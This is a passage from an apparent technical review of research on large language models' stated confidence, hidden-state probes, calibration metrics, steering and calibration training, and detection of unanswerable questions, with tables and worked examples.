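The forecasting study covers one kind of task, but *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compares stated confidence with probes on nine datasets of factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model gave its confidence as a percentage twice, first for its chance of success when instructed not to solve the problem, and then for the answer it had just given. For five open models, Kale also trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of each prompt, just before the model wrote its percentage.

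The table shows how much the best probe changed each measure relative to the stated confidence. A negative change in ECE is an improvement.

| Domain | ECE, before | AUROC, before | ECE, after | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logical | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematical | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The sampling may have inflated the calibration gains. Kale selected questions so that neither correct nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Keeping the 100 wrong answers and only 185 of the correct ones lowers its accuracy to 65%, so the model now appears overconfident by 25 points. A probe trained on the same selection learns the new success rate. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers, so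 the AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.15 are better evidence that hidden states add information.

Stated confidence usually separated correct from incorrect answers better when the model gave it after solving the problem. The biggest change was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. But for the same model on logical questions, it fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

Probes also did better after the model had answered, but waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as reading the question alone. Kale therefore trained a second predictor to estimate the later probe's score from the earlier hidden state, and calls this future confidence distillation. The training target is a probability instead of a right-or-wrong label, so a lucky correct answer might count as 0.6 rather than 1. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary probe before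 the model answered, 0.731 for the distilled predictor and 0.756 for the probe after the answer. For logic, the figures were 0.628, 0.696 and 0.722, and for mathematics they were 0.634, 0.652 and 0.668.

### Changing the prompt

Each of these comparisons asked for confidence in one way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested three ways on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing.

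If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. Before the experiment, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and passing, and 0.25 between labels and passing.

The formats also gave contradictory results on individual questions. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-2(1-p)$ points on average, so it is worthwhile when $p$ is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which implies an expected gain of at least 0.7 points from answering, yet they passed instead of answering in 26.8% of those cases. The correlations are low partly because the numbers varied so little, and these are small models from an older family. Still, a probe's lead over stated confidence may depend heavily on the format used to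 ask for that confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues then compared stated confidence, a probe and the agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. They used the five labels for stated confidence and recalibrated every signal separately for each combination of model and task. They also split the Brier score into parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\;\bar y(1-\bar y).$$

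Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability resembles ECE with squared gaps, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. A constant score has a resolution of zero.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
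| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score, because it stayed close to the average success rate and separated right from wrong answers poorly. Even its resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well it separated them, because recalibrating each combination separately gives easy tasks higher scores than hard ones. This raises the resolution without helping to tell which answers within a task are wrong.

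The probe in this study learned to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was correct. Some of its success on factual questions may come from the wording of the questions. At the first layer where the probe was informative, it failed to beat a classifier based only on the question's words in 9 of 11 cases. At its best layer it beat the classifier in all 11, but that layer was chosen from 21 using the same questions, which favours the probe.

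With this study included, there are five comparisons that differ in what they did with the labels:

| Comparison | Probe | Stated confidence | Lower ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues, forecasting | Trained on correctness | Raw | Probe |
| Kale | Trained on correctness | Raw | Probe |
| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | Trained on correctness | Recalibrated | Stated confidence |
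| *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | Trained on correctness | Recalibrated | Similar |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Trained on disagreement, then recalibrated | Recalibrated | Similar |

Only the last comparison recalibrated both signals. The probe has a clear advantage in calibration only where the stated confidence is raw.

A user's reply can also change how well each measure identifies correct answers. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence initially had an AUROC of 0.564, while a probe, the answer's likelihood and P(True) all scored about 0.85. After a user tried to persuade the model, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. The probe became worse at identifying correct answers but better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer.

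### Rounded numbers

Models rarely use the whole scale when they state their confidence as a percentage. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases, and GPT-5.2 most often gave 95.

Rounding can lower the AUROC because a tie between a correct and a wrong answer counts as half a success. Suppose a model gives six correct and four wrong answers. It states 95% for five of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones, and 80% for the other three. Of the 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one scores higher in 10, the two tie in 12, and the wrong one scores higher in 2. The AUROC is (10 + 6)/24, or 0.67. If the model had scored the correct answer higher in every tied pair, for example by stating 96% and 94% instead of 95% for both, the AUROC would be 0.92. If the model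 had no finer information, rounding doesn't lower the expected AUROC, because breaking ties at random would leave it unchanged. In practice, the six models' AUROCs remained fairly high.

Ties cause more trouble for abstention. Only 31.6% of Gemini's answers have a stated confidence below 100, so a system designed to withhold the least confident 40% has no basis for choosing the remaining 8.4%. A stated 100% also makes the Platt scaling formula divide by zero, so the researcher has to replace it with a slightly lower value first.

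Rounding has little effect on calibration error, since 95% and 97% differ by only two points. The larger problem is that the most commonly stated confidence values are so high. If the answers stated at 100% were right 85% of the time, they alone would add 0.10 to Gemini's calibration error.

### The case for asking, and the effect of longer reasoning

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with closed models and needs labelled answers only for recalibration. The stated confidence can be well calibrated even without that step. In Kale's tests, the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave after answering factual questions had a calibration error of 0.08. The probes on open models had an average error of 0.104, though on a different set of answers.

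Users can read a stated percentage directly, but the reasoning given with it may not explain how the model arrived at it. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

Longer reasoning may make a model's stated confidence more useful. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, put 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B and controlled how long it reasoned, adding "Wait," to make it continue if it stopped early. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. With the longest reasoning, the AUROC was 0.88, the same as for semantic entropy computed from ten short answers.

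The ten short answers used about 220 tokens in total, so Podolak and Verma also compared the methods at roughly equal cost.

| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Reasoning changed the model's answers, so these scores don't all describe the same ones. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 27% to 56%. The factual questions are a better test because accuracy barely changed (51% to 53%) while the AUROC rose by 0.18. Reasoning also removes much of the appeal of asking the model for its confidence, which is that generating a single number takes little compute.

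Other results conflict on whether reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets worsened calibration on questions about how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), moving from low to high reasoning raised the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini by 7 percentage points and that of a Claude model by 2.

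The studies may conflict partly because they varied different things. A model trained to reason can be better calibrated than one that isn't, even if extra reasoning beyond a certain point makes it overconfident. The benefit may also depend on whether reasoning brings up alternatives the model would otherwise have missed. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions. Full reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and barely changed the stated probabilities.

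## How a model forms its verbalised confidence, and training it to match a probe

The forecasting model in the previous section stated nearly the same probabilities with and without its reasoning, so the written reasoning cannot be their main source. To find the source, researchers alter hidden states and record how the stated confidence changes. Unlike probing, this method can show which information the model uses.

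### Before or after the request

A model might evaluate its answer only when it is asked for a rating, or it might do so as it finishes the answer and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, where they work. Their prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's answer, a newline, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model wrote a confidence class such as "Almost certain".

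A token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that token. The newline comes before any mention of a rating, so if its hidden state contains a confidence estimate, the model must have computed that estimate without being asked.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on the stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Added a high- or low-confidence direction to one token's state | Rose or fell; strongest in layers 21–25 at the newline and 30–35 at the colon |
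| Blanked out the answer, then restored one token's original state | Recovered partly with the newline (best at layer 25) and almost fully with the colon (after layer 30) |
| Replaced one token's state with an average over many questions | Partly disrupted at both tokens |
| Inserted the state from a different question | Moved towards the other question's confidence; strongest at layer 26 for the newline |

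The same changes to the token just after the newline had no comparable effect. The last experiment is the most informative because it tests whether the newline stores more than the content of the answer. Swapping in a state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence on a high-confidence one, although the visible question and answer stayed the same, whereas a state from another high-confidence question caused only the disruption that comes with any swap.

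To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed the digit in up to 21% of trials, compared with about 10% in the control. Blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit no more often than the control did. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the digits, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

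Kumaran and colleagues call this route the dominant one, but it cannot be the only one, because most digits stayed the same under every block. With the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon, blocking the direct link had no effect. The information presumably travelled through the tokens in between, some of which come after the request for a rating. The experiments are good evidence that the model evaluates its answer before it is asked for a rating, but they don't rule out further evaluation afterwards.

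The newline's state also predicted the stated confidence much better than the answer's token probabilities did, accounting for 38% of the variation, against 10% for six probability measures combined. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, information that predicts the stated confidence need not predict correctness. The stated confidence distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability.

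### Directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They used three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked the model to rate its chance of success without solving the problem. They then fitted one linear probe to predict the share of correct answers in 50 samples and another to predict the stated confidence. On test questions, the accuracy probe had an $R^2$ of up to 0.55, meaning it explained up to 55% of the variation, and the confidence probe had an $R^2$ of up to 0.85.

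The weights of each probe form a vector, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two such directions $a$ and $c$ is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot c}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

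Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with accuracy direction (1, 0) and confidence direction (0, 1). A question that the model usually gets wrong but answers confidently might have the state (0.2, 0.9), which gives an accuracy reading of 0.2 and a confidence reading of 0.9. Adding (0, −0.7) lowers the confidence reading to 0.2 and leaves the accuracy reading unchanged. When the two directions are orthogonal, one can therefore correct the stated confidence without changing the information about accuracy.

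Orthogonal directions allow two readings to vary separately, but the readings can still be correlated. If three questions have states with accuracy and confidence coordinates of (0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.9), both readings rise together even though the directions are at right angles. Near-orthogonality is also common in high dimensions. In a space of 3,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.017, so a value below 0.04 shows little more than a lack of alignment.

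Another test by Miao and Ungar is more persuasive. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them from the hidden states. A new confidence probe still reached 96–99% of the original $R^2$. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its $R^2$. The two sets of readings were still weakly related, with a correlation of up to 0.40 between their best-matched combinations.

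The result also depends on how one defines a direction. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the average hidden state of high-scoring cases minus that of low-scoring ones, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was +0.26 with the prompt that asked only for a rating and −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of getting it right. But the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, so the written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

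### Steering the stated number

To change the stated confidence directly, Miao and Ungar built a steering vector, a direction they add to the hidden states while the model writes. They asked the model to rate its confidence on each question, using eleven versions of the prompt that ranged from a warning that it was probably wrong to no comment at all. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its difficulty and topic out of the vector.

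During the rating they replace each hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector, rescaled to the typical length of a hidden state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the average stated confidence rose steadily with $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
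| Stated confidence (%) | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |

Vectors built on MATH also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though much less in Qwen than in the other two models. Vectors from base models worked on the instruction-tuned versions too.

A fixed $\alpha$ shifts all the ratings in the same direction, so it cannot correct overconfidence on one question and underconfidence on another. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a separate $\alpha$ for each question. The accuracy probe estimates the chance of success, and a curve like the one in the table gives the $\alpha$ that should produce a rating equal to that estimate. Linear interpolation gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.48 for an estimate of 70% and about −0.48 for an estimate of 30%. On MATH, this method reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360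 to 0.107 for Qwen.

These errors are differences between the average of 50 ratings and the accuracy over 50 attempts, so they are not comparable with errors measured on single answers. The procedure adds nothing to the probe's estimate, because the probe supplies the target, and anyone with enough access to steer the model could read the probe instead. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the direction controls the stated number. But several of the eleven prompts told the model which range of numbers to use, so the vector may partly represent following such instructions rather than doubt about the question.

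*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes another correction that varies by case. A fixed probe estimates how likely each response is to be confidently wrong, and the method uses this estimate to set how strongly it adjusts individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy because it partly reflects a model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The request for a rating did not mention this second step.

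The ratings predicted the model's choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Their AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice, averaged over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Token probabilities showed no such gap on average. The gap in the ratings was about as large for the four reasoning models as for the other four.

Such a gap can appear even if confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates five answers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, of which the first, third and fourth are correct, and withholds every answer rated below 0.5. The ratings then predict which answers it gives with an AUROC of 1, but predict which answers are correct with an AUROC of only 0.67.

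To test for this, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder predicted the later choice with a median AUROC of 0.64 but correctness with only 0.49. Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a separate component related to commitment, because noise alone would predict neither outcome. But if a model bases both its rating and its choice on the same noisy estimate of correctness, the noise will also predict the choice. Either way, the rating contains something that is unrelated to whether the answer is correct and that influences what the model does next.

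Kumaran found a similar pattern in the hidden states of Gemma 4 31B, read right after the answer and before the model saw the choice. One probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the cosine between their directions was −0.01. Kumaran also isolated the part of the confidence direction that was independent of token probabilities. Steering along this part towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, so it affects behaviour as well as the rating.

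*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) provides some further support from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The model appears to use assertive wording by default unless some internal features associated with uncertainty override this. Changing those features affected hedging, abstention and numerical confidence together.

These results help reconcile the two papers from March 2026. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, whereas Miao and Ungar attribute its errors to a failure to express information the model already has. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of finished answers. Miao and Ungar used much smaller models and studied predictions about problems the models had not attempted, so there was no answer to evaluate. A model could form an evaluation right after its answer and still have a confidence direction that differs from its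 accuracy direction.

However, both interpretations go further than the evidence. The extra information at the newline predicts the stated number, but Kumaran's later analysis suggests that little of it is about whether the answer is correct. An accuracy probe is trained on labels that the model doesn't have, so its success shows that the hidden states contain information about accuracy. It doesn't show that the model has formed an estimate and then failed to state it.

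### Probe-SD: replacing the stated numbers

If stated confidence partly measures the wrong thing, rescaling it can't fully repair it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, instead trained a model to state the probe's estimate. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation or Probe-SD, needs hidden states only to prepare the training data:

1. They fit a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer, using TriviaQA questions.
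2. The reasoning model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores every response.
3. A program overwrites the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the final line and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence number.
4. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rates from 1 to 5 how well the wording fits the new number. For each question, it starts with the responses whose scores are closest to the question's average and keeps the first one that earns a 5.
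5. They fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

One training question asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York and stated a confidence of 85, both in its reasoning and at the end. The probe gave 0.665, so the program changed both numbers to 66. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the program left York in place because the method corrects only the confidence.

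The table compares the calibration error of the original stated confidence with that of three alternatives. The recalibrated column uses isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA. The last column uses a variant in which every response to a question gets that question's average probe score. "New" is the average over three other sets of factual questions.

| Model and questions | Original | Recalibrated | Probe-SD | Question-level variant |
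|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-14B, new | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Ministral-3-8B, new | 0.634 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.089 |

On TriviaQA, simple recalibration worked about as well as Probe-SD. Probe-SD did better on the new questions, which are much harder. Qwen's accuracy fell from 73% to 26% on them, and a correction learned at the higher accuracy no longer fit. Probe-SD also raised the AUROC on these questions, from 0.715 to 0.783 for Qwen and from 0.636 to 0.783 for Ministral, which isotonic rescaling cannot do. Reading the original Qwen probe directly would still have given a lower average error, about 0.056.

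The gain in calibration comes from the new confidence values, not from fine-tuning itself. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on responses that kept their original confidence values, the error on new questions was 0.522.

They also tried labelling each response with the share of the model's answers to that question that were correct. These labels are closer to the true success rates than the probe's scores are, yet they produced a worse model, with an error of 0.227 on new questions. To find out why, they combined the two kinds of label. Keeping the probe's ranking but using the values of the success-rate labels gave an error of 0.145, while the reverse gave 0.233. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from its ranking. Xi and colleagues suggest that this ranking is easier to learn because it depends only on information in the model's hidden states. Success rates also vary for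 reasons not reflected in those states. A model can memorise this variation for the training questions but cannot apply it to others.

Probe-SD inherits the probe's weaknesses. Among several answers to the same question, the Qwen probe ranked correct ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.650, so it mostly identifies questions the model tends to get right. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the probe gave an average score of 0.67 to wrong answers that the model chose regardless of the order of the options. The trained model did not detect these errors either.

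### An internal state or a better mapping

Xi and colleagues' results leave open what the trained model's stated confidence reflects. It might depend on an internal state that varies with the particular answer, or the model might have learned what confidence to state for each kind of question. The question-level variant, which assigns the same number to every response to a question, does better on new questions than labels for individual responses. This favours the second explanation, at least for much of the improvement.

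Caution is also needed because the probe read the hidden states of the reasoning model, but the fine-tuning started from the base model. The training scores therefore describe the states of a different version. The two versions probably share much of their knowledge, and the trained model's confidence follows the probe's scores closely, but it could also do so if the model had learned to recognise difficult questions from their wording. The surface baseline does not rule this out, because it used features such as response length, hesitation words and token probabilities, not the wording of the question.

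Training on correctness alone, without a probe, can also work well. ConfTuner, which Xi and colleagues ran once on Qwen for comparison, trains only the final confidence number. On the new questions, it had a slightly higher calibration error than Probe-SD (0.125 against 0.113) but ranked answers better (0.815 against 0.783). However, when the model's reasoning also mentioned a confidence, the final number differed from the one in the reasoning by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

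In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. When the model stated a confidence $p$, it received a reward of $2p-p^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. As in the forecasting experiment, the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being correct. Training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and changed accuracy little (34.5% to 35.8%). The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

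Guo and colleagues also compared the trained model's internals with the original's. Token probabilities differed mainly at the confidence digit, but the relations among hidden states at that position were almost the same in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that already existed. The results are consistent with the model learning to map existing information to the stated number more accurately, but similar hidden states don't show which information the number uses.

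A second version of their model learned to insert an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. A correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected score when the chance of a correct answer is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. This training changed the later layers considerably more, so the marker probably required a new internal state and not just a new mapping.

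A model can be well calibrated without evaluating its own reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment on models that process images and text, in which researchers hid some or all of a model's reasoning before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it. In a model trained for calibration, confidence changed even less than in the original. Its stated confidence could still be a good estimate of whether it had answered the question correctly, but it did not assess the steps the model had written.

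Swapping hidden states between questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would be a more direct test of a model after calibration training. If a state taken from just after a well-known answer raised the model's stated confidence in an obscure one, the trained confidence would depend on that state and not only on the question's wording. That would not show that the state tracks the truth. *Not One Belief* applied a probe trained on correctness to wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when asked again, and the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions. The pattern did not hold up on new questions for four of the other models tested. Where it does occur, a model trained to match such a probe could learn to state more confidence in an error because it has repeated it.

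## Wrong answers and unanswerable questions measured on the same model

The probes in the last three sections mostly predicted whether answers to answerable questions were right. A system that decides when to answer also receives questions with no answer, and a score that detects either wrong answers or unanswerable questions may miss the other. On SelfAware, for example, hedge words identified unanswerable questions fairly well but barely detected wrong answers. Much of the work on answerability in hidden states started with a narrower case, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

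### Answerability in models that answer anyway

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model's hidden states distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones even when the model invents an answer. They used three open models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 comes with unanswerable questions. For the other two datasets, they created unanswerable questions by replacing a paragraph that contained the answer with a similar one that did not.

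Their probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply, trained on 800 questions per dataset. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for finding unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model. The last row gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in the test sets.

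| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt with a hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Every question called unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, the model tried to answer most of the unanswerable questions, even though the probe could identify them. Telling the model what to do if a question was unanswerable closed most of the gap between its responses and the probe's predictions without using hidden states, but made its answers to answerable questions somewhat worse. The results on Natural Questions are less impressive than they look, because 69% of that test set is unanswerable.

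As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had added information from other words. It scored between 15 and 48, lower than labeling every question unanswerable would. The baseline is weak because the initial vector for the first token of a reply contains no information about the question, so the probe's score doesn't measure how well the question's wording alone predicts whether it is answerable.

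To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers calculated the smallest change to the hidden states that would prevent any linear classifier from predicting answerability. They applied this change to Flan-UL2 at the first step of each reply to SQuAD questions. The F1 score of the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model uses this information when it declines to answer. But accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change affected more than answerability.

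### One direction for unanswerable questions

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) replaces the trained classifier with a difference of averages, the method Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used to predict correctness. Subtracting the average hidden state for answerable training questions from the average for unanswerable ones, at one layer and token position, gives a direction. A high score along this direction marks a new question as unanswerable.

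Logistic regression can give a large weight to a number that differs only slightly between the groups if this helps separate the training examples. A difference of averages weights each number by how much it differs between the groups, so it is less able to fit peculiarities of one dataset.

Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. To choose one, Lavi and colleagues told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage did not contain the answer. They then added each candidate to the hidden states, measured the probability $p$ of the token "un", and kept the direction with the highest average log-odds, $\log p - \log(1-p)$. In both models they tested, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the chosen direction came from a layer near the middle.

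The direction did slightly worse than logistic regression on questions from the dataset used to find it. Its average F1 score was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 86.5% and 87.8% for logistic regression. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that the direction found fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression.

The direction often needed a new threshold on a new dataset. With a direction and threshold from SQuAD, Llama's scores flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but also 83.6% of its answerable ones. A threshold chosen on labelled MuSiQue questions flagged 76.7% of the unanswerable questions and 22.8% of the answerable ones. With new thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 21 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons did not include a classifier with a new threshold, which might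 have recovered some of its losses. With the original thresholds, the direction was better in 14 of 24.

Adding the direction at full strength made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore controls whether the models decline, but pushing along it doesn't make them better at choosing which questions to decline. Part of this control comes from how the researchers chose the direction, since they selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable".

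Some of its apparent mistakes were labeling errors in the dataset. When the researchers examined 100 misclassified questions by hand, they judged 26 to be mislabeled. One passage described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine, yet the dataset listed "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable.

### Three groups of questions and two scores

These experiments measured answerability without checking whether the answers to answerable questions were right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured both answerability and correctness on the same models. Five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered a balanced sample of 240 or 300 SelfAware questions. Each question fell into one of three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, or unanswerable.

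Wagner trained logistic regressions on either output confidence or the hidden state, using the same labels for both, which keeps the comparison fair. Output confidence consisted of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token's distribution. The hidden state came from the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives AUROCs, and its correctness rows use only answerable questions.

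| Source and target | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Output confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, answerability | 0.97–0.99 for all five models | | | | |

Output confidence predicted answerability poorly in every model. Hidden states contained information about both answerability and correctness, at least in the three larger models. The correctness figures are uncertain because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. For Gemma's hidden-state probe, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.76.

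The average scores for Gemma show the pattern more directly, on a scale where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Group | Output confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable question | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Gemma's confidence was about the same for answers to unanswerable questions as for wrong answers to answerable ones. The answerability score was nearly the same for wrong answers as for correct ones.

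A confidence threshold of 0.3 does not solve the problem, even though only correct answers average above it, because individual scores vary so much. Suppose the confidence scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the answerability scores follow one with a standard deviation of 0.5, which are roughly the values the averages imply. Suppose also that the two scores are independent within each group. The table shows the share of each group that a system would answer under different rules.

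| Rule for answering | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0 | 78% | 41% | 48% |
| Confidence above 0.99 | 41% | 11% | 15% |
| Answerability above 0 | 96% | 96% | 4% |
| Both above 0 | 75% | 39% | 2% |

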